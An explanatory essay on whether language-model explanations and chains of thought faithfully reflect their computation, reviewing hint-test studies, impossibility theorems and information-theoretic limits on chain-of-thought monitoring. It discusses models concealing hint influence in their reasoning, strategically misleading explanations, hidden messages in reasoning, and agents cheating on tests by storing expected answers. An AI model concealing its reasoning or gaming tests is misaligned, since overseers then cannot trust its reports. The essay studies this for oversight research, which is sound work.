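# Faithful explanations from language models: theorems and evidence from neuron activity

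## What makes an explanation faithful, and what a theorem has to specify

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They can also write reasons for their answers, called explanations or rationales. Reasoning written before the final answer is called a chain of thought. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. Explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful by default, because a model produces them as it produces any other text, by predicting what should come next. A description of how a person might reach the answer is often a good prediction, even if the model reached it differently.

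A model asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from might answer Sweden and explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman, who was Swedish. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) use this example in *NeuroFaith* to point out that a model can reach the right answer in two ways. It can identify the director and then the director's country, or it can go straight from the film to the country without using Bergman at all. The model may give the same explanation either way. If it skipped the step about Bergman, the explanation is factually correct but misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

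Most readers would find the Bergman explanation convincing, which makes it plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that plausibility be kept separate from faithfulness. They describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation persuasive, and assumes it describes how the model reached the prediction. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because only someone who already understood the model could tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful. They also rule out measuring faithfulness against correct answers, because an explanation can accurately describe the computation behind a wrong answer. For example, if a model internally represents Federico Fellini as the director of *Persona*, answers Italy, and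 explains that Fellini made the film, the explanation is faithful even though it is factually wrong.

### Looking inside the model

To find out which route a model took, a researcher has to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Current language models pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which the next layer updates. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so most researchers work with directions or whole vectors.

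A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. If a probe finds "Ingmar Bergman" in the hidden state at the word *Persona*, information about the director is available to the model, but the model may not use it to answer. Activation patching tests whether the model uses such information. The researcher runs the model on Fellini's *La Strada*, copies a hidden state from that run into the *Persona* run, and records whether the answer changes from Sweden to Italy. If it does, the answer depends on something in that state, but further swaps are needed to tell whether it is the director, the film or the country. In steering, the researcher pushes the model's behaviour one way by adding a vector to the hidden states during a run, such as a direction associated with Italian directors.

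### Four readings of "faithful"

Formal work on explanations uses the word in at least four senses, and the *Persona* model can pass on some and fail on others.

On the predictive reading, a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Someone who has read an explanation that mentions Bergman will expect the model to answer Sweden for *The Seventh Seal*, another of his films, and will probably be right. But a model that had memorised a country for every film would give the same answer, so it could pass this test with that shortcut.

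The informational reading concerns how much the explanation reveals about the answer once the question is known. The usual measure is conditional mutual information, I(E;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,E), where X is the question, E the explanation, Y the answer, and H the remaining uncertainty. The words "who was Swedish" give the answer away. But if the model answers Sweden on every run, there is no uncertainty to remove, so the measure is zero however good the explanation is.

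On the causal reading, a faithful explanation has to affect the answer, so it must come before the answer. To test this, a researcher changes "Bergman" to "Fellini" in the chain of thought and checks whether the answer becomes Italy. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a good case that affecting the answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for describing the real reasoning. The model may work out the answer to an easy question before it writes anything. The chain of thought could then accurately report that earlier computation, and editing it would change nothing. The text could also carry a hidden message, and the answer would then depend on the text for reasons no reader could see.

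On a closely related reading to the causal one, an explanation is faithful if it names the causes of the answer, whatever effect the explanation itself has. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) defines two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect is how far the model's answer distribution moves, on average, when only that concept changes. The explanation-implied effect is the rate at which the model's explanations cite the concept as influential. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across concepts. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job and chooses the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the genders are swapped and all else stays the same, it chooses the other candidate, who is now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cite skills, traits and age, but never gender.

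The strictest definition of faithfulness requires the explanation to match the model's internal computation. One formal version is causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a simple algorithm (film to director, director to country) to have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. The *Persona* explanation meets this standard only if something inside the model represents the director, and the answer changes to another director's country when a researcher substitutes that director's representation.

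Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, build their definition on causal abstraction and break it into four desiderata:

- **Causal relevance:** the written steps matter, so that replacing one with its negation should disturb the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on an ulterior factor.
- **Completeness:** the explanation discloses every critical cause.
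- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logical correctness.

They call the four jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement seems better, because the Fellini model's explanation is factually wrong, and a definition that excluded it for that reason would again be measuring correctness rather than faithfulness.

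Barez and colleagues also cite a case from a real model that looks much like the *Persona* shortcut. Earlier researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it combined addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it did the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits.

### What behavioural tests found

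Few users can examine a model's internals this way, and most of the evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone. In the most common design, the hint test, a researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a planted suggestion, such as "a professor thinks the director of *Persona* was Danish". If the answer switches to Denmark, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions the professor.

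Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted explicit answers in prompts and found that when the models used them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged doing so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

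Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases across the five text-based kinds. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the lowest-scoring model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases and the highest-scoring model in 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation. The kind of hint mattered more, with models acknowledging a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but a false reminder of their own previous answer only 35.5%. A cruder keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Young takes this gap as a sign of suppression, but final answers are short and leave out most reasoning of every kind.

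A model can switch to the hinted option by chance, so *CRoS* (2026) restricts the test to questions the model first answers correctly, uses wrong answers as hints, and asks open-ended questions where a chance match is unlikely. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) sampled three small models up to 500 times per question and condition, and measured a hint's influence as a change in probability. On average, a hint added a roughly constant amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer (the logarithm of p/(1−p)). A professor's opinion added the most, while a friend's and a dog's added nearly equal amounts. Two of the models moved towards the hint even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. These results complicate the usual scoring, because many of the runs that give the hinted answer would have given it without the hint. For example, if a hint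 adds 1 to the log-odds, an answer with a 30% chance rises only to about 54%.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, moved the test closer to how people use AI agents. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's leanings, such as political ones, in either the user's message or material returned by a tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw emails and notes. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the chain of thought recorded the decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when it had to infer the preference from emails and notes. Pooled over both formats, the gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone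 would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

All these rates depend on judging whether a text acknowledges a hint, which makes them less reliable. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 transcripts: a set of text patterns, the same patterns backed by a panel of three language models, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

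| Share judged to acknowledge the hint | Patterns only | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the panel and seventh under Sonnet. The two methods disagree most on hints that cite an expert, where Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.06. In 883 of those cases, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not; the reverse happened twice. Young thinks the pattern matcher detects a mention of the professor, while Sonnet looks for signs that the answer relied on him. Young had no hand-labelled sample, so the data don't show which classifier is right. The judges used by Gema and colleagues agreed more closely, at about 0.75 on a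 different agreement statistic, but still differed on absolute rates and on the ranking of some models.

### The case for the defence

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models leave hints out of their chain of thought but deny that this makes it unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that went into a computation spread over a whole network, so a missing hint may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. Their hint test on three small models flagged at least 80% of cases as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the flagged chains, including one that replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, which suggests that the answers partly depended on the text.

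They also drew 16 samples per question. The chance that Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%, while the other two models stayed below 50%. The extra samples barely helped for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. This isn't very reassuring, since a user normally sees one sample.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and chain of thought c. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the chain the model wrote after seeing it. The direct effect is the average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c), and the indirect effect is the average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c). To measure the indirect effect in the *Persona* case, the researcher deletes the professor from the prompt, keeps the reasoning the model wrote after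 seeing his hint, and checks whether Denmark remains more likely. For professor hints, the indirect effect differed from zero in all their main settings, even though the chains did not mention the hint.

Those chains therefore affect the answer, and they do well on the causal reading. But someone reading the argument for Denmark still wouldn't know that a professor's hint had influenced it. Much of the dispute arises because Barez and colleagues make completeness part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava do not. A weakness in Zaman and Srivastava's measurement is that their automated judge of whether a chain mentions the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, they reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of the tests on chains containing no hint words.

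Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations on the predictive reading. They gave 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions built from real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. For each question they picked a similar record from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two features. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to the second record, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. Their score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

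NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in predictors' accuracy from seeing an explanation, divided by the largest improvement possible. If predictors score 70% without the explanation and 79% with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of records, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer from this that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

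That is evidence that explanations carry information about behaviour. But depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

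Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will stop being informative as models improve and are no longer swayed by hints. That may happen, but the subtler cues used by Gema and colleagues still influence models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified a deeper problem with all these tests in 2020. Many measures of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two routes from *Persona* to Sweden violate this assumption because they reach the same answer through different reasoning. A further question could sometimes distinguish them. If told to suppose that Bergman was Danish, a model that goes through the director should answer Denmark, while a model that uses only the shortcut should not. But the new prompt may trigger a different computation from the one under study, so even a clear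 result does not explain the original answer.

### What a theorem has to fix

A proof can establish more than a sample of test questions can, but only for the exact statement it proves. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a model inside its "removal wrapper" scores exactly 1 on the hint tests. The score is the fraction of explanations that credit the hint, among answers that switched to it. The proof requires that the model is deterministic, that at least one hint changes an answer, and that an auxiliary model correctly recognises whether an explanation credits the hint. The last condition is a strong assumption, given how much Young's classifiers disagreed. The score also covers only planted hints, so the proof doesn't establish whether Bergman influenced the answer "Sweden".

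Any theorem about faithful explanations therefore has to specify which models it covers. A result for deterministic models does not automatically apply to models that sample their answers, and a result for small circuits or decision trees may not apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The theorem also has to specify whether the explanation is free text, a highlighted part of the input, or a short program, whether its length is limited, and whether it is written before or after the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, so on the causal reading there is no faithfulness for a theorem to guarantee. The theorem also has to define faithfulness, using one of the four readings or something equally definite, because the *Persona* shortcut passes some readings and fails others.

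A theorem also has to state how large an error it allows and over which inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must deviate from the model's reasoning for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. The choice of inputs matters because an explanation that is right for 99% of films may still be wrong for the ones someone cares about.

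Finally, a theorem has to specify whether the model may be trying to mislead. If its errors are accidental, a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often its explanations fail. A model that misleads strategically could explain itself accurately where it expects to be checked and falsely elsewhere, or it could hide a second message in innocent-looking reasoning. A guarantee against such a model has to hold for the worst explanation it could produce, so an average over ordinary questions is not enough.

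## Limits on explanations shorter than the model

A language model's weights, together with the code that runs them, describe its behaviour perfectly, but they are useless as an explanation because nobody could read them. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that a small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter, while a person reading English day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. A readable explanation therefore has to be far shorter than the model, and it isn't obvious how faithful it can be.

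Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed dozens of impossibility claims and listed "unexplainability" as unproven, but one version of a related claim, "incomprehensibility", as proven. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) offers a theorem that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must have some error. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The theorem follows almost from this definition, because an explanation that gives the model's output for every input is itself a program for the model, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. But the error could be as small as one wrong answer in a billion, which few people would mind.

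Suzuki and Wang's result is more informative because it includes the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model. They prove that an explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful when the environment is complex and the model performs well.

### The theorem

Let Q(y|x) be the probability that an AI system gives output y for input x. The system may be a language model, an image generator or an ordinary deterministic program. An explanation e of the system's response to x is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpretation function, can calculate the probability of every possible output from e, to any precision. The explanation may be in English, as long as the interpretation function can turn it into these probabilities. Suzuki and Wang require the probabilities to be recoverable because otherwise a unique label would be enough, such as "417" in a numbered list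 of all AI systems. Their definition is the strictest form of the predictive reading of faithfulness described earlier.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x), measures the complexity of the task. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because one line of code prints them. Most strings of a million random bits have a complexity close to a million, because no program that prints such a string is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

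The theorem is then, for every system, input and output:

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- −log Q(y|x) measures how unexpected the output is under the system's own probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, it is in bits: 0 if the system was certain to produce y, and 1,000 if the probability was 2 to the power −1,000. A low average over the correct outputs means good performance.
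- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character (7 for plain English text in ASCII). L|e| is therefore the most bits the explanation can take up.
- 2 log(L|e| + 1) is a small extra cost for marking where the explanation ends.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output. It is negative, so it weakens the bound.

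The same inequality holds on average over inputs and outputs drawn from the environment. If the average complexity is high and the system predicts well, the explanations have to be long.

Suppose an output has a complexity of 70,000 bits and the system predicts it well, with −log Q(y|x) = 1,000. Ignoring c, the explanation terms must account for the other 69,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, an explanation of 9,853 characters contributes 68,971 bits and the logarithmic term adds about 32, which is just enough. A completely faithful explanation of this one response therefore needs about 9,850 characters, or roughly 1,750 English words.

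### Why the inequality holds

The proof is a coding argument. A sender wants to transmit y to a receiver who already has x. The sender first transmits the explanation e, which the receiver uses to calculate the probability of every possible output. The receiver then divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with each segment as wide as that output's probability. The sender now only has to identify the segment for y, which takes fewer digits if the segment is wider. Suzuki and Wang use a standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, to show that −log Q(y|x) digits plus at most 4 more are enough.

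The message consists of the explanation, a marker for where it ends, and the digits that locate y. Together with a fixed decoder, it forms a program that outputs y from x. Since C(y|x) is the length of the shortest such program, the message and decoder together can't be shorter than C(y|x). The constant c accounts for the lengths of the decoder and the interpretation function.

The choice of C(y|x) as the measure of complexity matters because two alternatives fail. Entropy, the average uncertainty in the correct output, is a lower bound on any system's average −log Q, so an inequality with entropy on the right would hold however short the explanation was. Suzuki and Wang show that the complexity of the environment's whole probability distribution also fails. They take a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability between two outputs, one of them extremely complex. The new distribution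 can be arbitrarily complex, yet a system that uses the simple original performs almost perfectly and has a short, complete explanation.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem places no limit on explanations of a yes-or-no answer. A program that prints "yes" is only a few characters long, so C(y|x) is smaller than the constant subtracted from it, and the bound is negative. The same is true of the answer "Sweden" to the question about the director of *Persona*. Most of the behavioural tests described earlier used multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the theorem doesn't limit explanations of any single answer to those questions.

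Long outputs don't always give a useful bound either. If a system outputs 70,000 fair coin flips, C(y|x) is probably close to 70,000, but so is −log Q(y|x), so the two cancel and give no useful lower bound on the explanation's length. "Each bit is a fair coin flip" is a short and completely faithful explanation. The explanation has to be long only when the system reliably produces information that no short program could compute from the input, such as the text of a memorised book.

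Even then, the explanation may give no reason for the response. Suppose that a deterministic model always responds to a certain prompt with the same 10,000-character essay. The statement "the output is the following text", followed by the essay, correctly assigns probability 1 to the essay and 0 to every other output. It therefore counts as a completely faithful explanation, though it gives no reason for any sentence in the essay and is about as easy to read as the essay itself. C(y|x) can never be much greater than the length of y, since a program can always quote y in full. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of a single response to be much longer than the response.

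The constant c includes, with a minus sign, the length of the interpretation function, so a longer function weakens the bound. A program that understood ordinary English explanations would need a great deal of background knowledge. If it took up 70,000 bits, which is less than 9 kilobytes, it would cancel the entire bound in the worked example. The interpretation function could even contain a copy of the model, and "run the model" would then be a complete explanation. Suzuki and Wang's theorem would still be true, but c would be so large and negative that the inequality would no longer restrict anything. The theorem is informative about outputs, or collections of outputs, that contain much more information than the interpretation function does.

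Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also applies to what happens inside a model. If a researcher appends the model's internal states to its output and treats the result as a new, longer output, a completely faithful explanation has to reproduce those states as well. The theorem then covers the model's computation, and the bound can become very large, because a program that reproduces billions of activations may need most of the model's weights. But this is a strange standard for an explanation. "The model represented Bergman and used that to reach Sweden" may be exactly what a researcher wants to know, and it would fail because it leaves out the activation values.

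They also argue that a global explanation, which covers a system's response to every input, must be longer, up to a constant, than any explanation for a single input. Taken literally, this is wrong for a system that repeats its input. "Copy the input" is a short global explanation, while a completely faithful explanation of the response to one long input has to contain that input. But their conclusion still holds, because the receiver in the coding argument already has x, so the sender can transmit the global explanation in place of e.

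The coding argument also gives a stronger bound for global explanations when the sender transmits the answers to many questions together, because the sender has to transmit the explanation only once. Suppose that a model correctly names the director's country for 100,000 films, with near certainty, and that each answer contains 3 bits of information that no short program could work out from the title. A global explanation then needs about 300,000 bits, or 43,000 characters, because it has to contain those facts. "The model recalls the director, then the director's country" is short and may describe the computation well, but it is incomplete because it omits the table of directors and countries.

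People normally ask for explanations that leave such things out. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem does not cover these explanations, because it treats only complete faithfulness, and they leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work. They nevertheless conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That is reasonable for large language models, but the theorem does not show how incomplete the explanations will be. A regulator would treat a short explanation that predicts 99.9% of answers very differently from one that predicts 60%, though both are incomplete.

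Two further limits come from Kolmogorov complexity itself. No program can compute it in general, so nobody can check how complex a real environment is. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that natural language is complex, citing as support how poorly text generation worked before large models. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so a short program that takes a century to run counts as a short explanation even though no one could follow it.

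Someone who needs complete faithfulness can still get it by giving up performance. For example, a bank could decide loans with a small decision tree, which would itself be a complete explanation of every decision. Suzuki and Wang mention this option, and it may suit applications where a simpler system is good enough.

### Feature attributions

A researcher can ask which parts of the input affected a model's output without describing the model's whole behaviour. A feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income, a number for how much it contributed to the output. Some researchers grade a written explanation by whether it cites the words with the highest attributions, so the grades will be misleading if the attributions are.

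Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than guessing at some basic questions. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be a set of typical examples or a single blank one. Both also have two properties that seem desirable:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over the baseline.
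- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns what happens when one feature changes by a limited amount, for example whether a loan applicant's score would rise or fall with a slightly higher income. A user sees only the attributions and has to choose between two hypotheses about this. Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly switches to the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

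specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions made of straight-line pieces outside that range, which is true of ordinary neural networks of reasonable size.

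Suppose a loan model's only feature is income, and an applicant's score and the average score over the baseline are both 0.6. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But the score could be rising, falling or flat near the applicant's income, because in each case some model has scores at distant incomes that bring the average to 0.6. The attribution is 0 in all three cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a pay rise would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the class of models includes some that depend on income alone.

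This is a worst-case result, which trained networks might avoid. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution methods predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at that point), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for a family of very simple one-variable models, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time.

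None of these experiments used a language model, and the formal theorem assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof works for discrete features with more than a few possible values, which would cover words. So if an attribution method gives "professor" a score of zero in a hint test, a grader can't safely conclude that the hint had no effect or mark down an explanation for citing it.

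The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and other methods are dependable in some special cases. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. For larger changes, the dependable approach is to make the changes and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, repeated runs can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, with accuracy approaching 100% as the number of runs grows. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. In their example with ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

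Grouping features may be another way to make progress. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for much simpler functions than those used by Bilodeau and colleagues. Attributions that score each feature separately fail with even one group of correlated features. The paper also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together. In text, this suggests scoring "Ingmar Bergman" as a unit, since either name alone may not affect the model's output much.

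### When the questions change

An explanation that predicts a model well on today's questions may do badly on tomorrow's. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, gives a short theorem about this. It compares a "ground-truth model" with a simpler model based on an explanation. Their average losses on the original data differ by at most a small amount ε₀, but there is some region A of the data where the explanation's loss is higher by at least δ on average. Now change the data so that a share λ comes from A and the rest from the original mixture. The explanation's loss then exceeds the ground-truth model's by at least

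λδ − ε₀

The proof uses a weighted average. The share λ contributes at least λδ to the gap, and the remaining share can reduce the gap by at most ε₀, so the gap is at least λδ − ε₀. If δ is 0.5, ε₀ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.04.

The theorem is weaker than Li's summary of it, in which a modest shift exposes the explanation's hidden error but leaves the ground-truth model unchanged. It limits the change in the ground-truth model's loss to λB, where B is the largest possible loss, and λB is always at least as large as the guaranteed gap. The theorem also assumes that a region like A exists. A simplified explanation must differ from the model somewhere, but it could differ only on scattered inputs that hardly affect the loss.

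Li defines faithfulness as agreement with the true relationships in the data, not with a model's computation. The argument also applies to explanations of a language model if the model replaces the ground truth and the loss is 1 when the explanation mispredicts the model's answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose an explanation of how a model answers film questions predicts 99% of its answers and fails only on silent films, which make up 1% of the questions. If a random 20% of the questions are replaced with questions about silent films, the error rises to 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

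Li's remedy is to collect many explanations that are all close to the truth and support accurate predictions. In one experiment, GPT-4o predicted simulated credit scores with a typical error (root mean square) of 5.97 points without an explanation of how the scores worked, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10% noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. The imperfect explanation improved the predictions, but the experiment provides no evidence that it described what GPT-4o was computing.

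### Partial explanations that survive

None of the three results rules out explanations that answer a specific question about a specific set of inputs. One example is "If the professor's remark is deleted from this prompt, the answer changes from Denmark to Sweden." Suzuki and Wang's bound does not apply to this explanation because it doesn't describe the whole output distribution. It also doesn't depend on attributions, since a researcher can check it by running the model with and without the remark, using several samples if the answers vary. A change in the mix of questions can't make it false because it is only about this prompt.

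Broader rules can also work if they come with a stated range and a measured error rate. "For this collection of films, the model's answer is the director's country, with exceptions in 1% of cases" can be short because it leaves out the table of countries. Li's bound on the change in the ground-truth model's loss also applies to the explanation, so if a share λ of the questions comes from any new source, the error rate can rise by at most λ. With a 1% error rate and a 5% shift, the rule is still right at least 94% of the time. This guarantee depends on the estimate of the shift, and a deployed model may receive questions unlike any in the test collection.

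Claims about a model's internals can be partial in the same way. A researcher might use activation patching to show that, on these films, the answer depends on the model's representation of the director. This claim describes one step of the computation and omits billions of activation values. None of the three results rules out such a claim, although finding the parts of a network responsible for that step can be computationally hard.

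## What the written reasoning can reveal about the output

An explanation can leave out most of a model's computation and still be useful. A company that runs a coding agent may only want to know whether the agent is about to cheat on its tests, and the agent's chain of thought may reveal this. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of the output, such as cheating, from the chain of thought. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove limits on monitorability and propose a way to train for it.

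Their theory has four variables:

- **X** is the prompt, such as a programming problem with two example tests.
- **Z** is the chain of thought.
- **O** is the output, such as the finished program.
- **Y** is a property of the output, such as whether the program just stores the two expected answers.

The model writes Z after reading X, and then writes O after reading both. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on X and O.

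A monitor is a person or program that guesses Y. The first theorem compares two ideal monitors, one that reads only the prompt, X, and one that also reads the chain of thought, Z. Both know the exact probability of everything the model might write and guess the most likely value of Y. The uplift, δ, is how much more accurate the second monitor is than the first. If a model cheats on 40% of its attempts at a problem, the first monitor guesses "honest" and is right 60% of the time. If the chain of thought always shows whether the model will cheat, the second monitor is always right, so the uplift is 0.4.

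### How much accuracy the reasoning can add

The theorem uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose cheating is 50% likely given the prompt alone and 90% likely given the prompt and a particular chain of thought. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

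Conditional mutual information, I(Y;Z|X), is the average of this divergence over all prompts and chains of thought. It therefore measures how far the reasoning typically moves an ideal monitor's beliefs about Y. (This is equivalent to the earlier definition as a reduction in uncertainty.) Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The uplift can't be negative because an ideal monitor can always ignore the reasoning. The proof of the upper limit has three steps. First, the monitor's expected accuracy on a question is the probability of its best guess, and reading the reasoning can't raise this by more than the total change in the probabilities, Σ|p(y|x,z) − p(y|x)|. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits that total change to √(2 KL). Third, the average of √(2 KL) is at most the square root of twice the average KL. The average KL is I(Y;Z|X), so the upper limit is √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

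If the reasoning carries no information about Y, the theorem rules out any uplift. Otherwise, its bound is often too weak to be useful. For a yes-or-no property, the prompt-only monitor is right at least half the time, so the uplift can never exceed 0.5. The theorem's bound is lower than that only when I(Y;Z|X) is below 0.125 nats, but the reasoning can carry up to 0.693 nats about such a property.

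The first step of the proof can be tightened. Probabilities add up to 1, so if one value of Y becomes more likely, the others must become less likely by the same total amount. The gain is therefore at most half the total change, which improves the bound to √(I(Y;Z|X)/2). For a yes-or-no property, this bound is informative for values of I(Y;Z|X) up to 0.5 nats.

Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no property that is close to 50–50 given the prompt, the monitor needs at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

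Information about a rare property may not improve accuracy. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its runs, and its reasoning contains a suspicious remark in 2.5% of runs, including every run in which it cheats. After a suspicious remark, the chance of cheating is 40%, so "honest" is still the better guess. An ideal monitor therefore guesses "honest" every time and is right 99% of the time, whether or not it reads the reasoning. The uplift in accuracy is zero, even though the reasoning carries 0.039 nats of information about cheating and removes about 70% of the uncertainty. The reasoning would still be very useful in practice, because inspecting only the suspicious runs would catch every case of cheating. For rare properties, it is better to count missed cases and false alarms separately.

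### Information about something else

A chain of thought can say a lot about the output without saying anything about the property of interest. The second theorem divides up the information that the reasoning carries about the output:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first term on the right is information about the property, and the second is information about the rest of the output once the property is known. The equation follows from the chain rule for mutual information and the assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Under that assumption, the reasoning provides no further information about Y once the prompt and the output are known.

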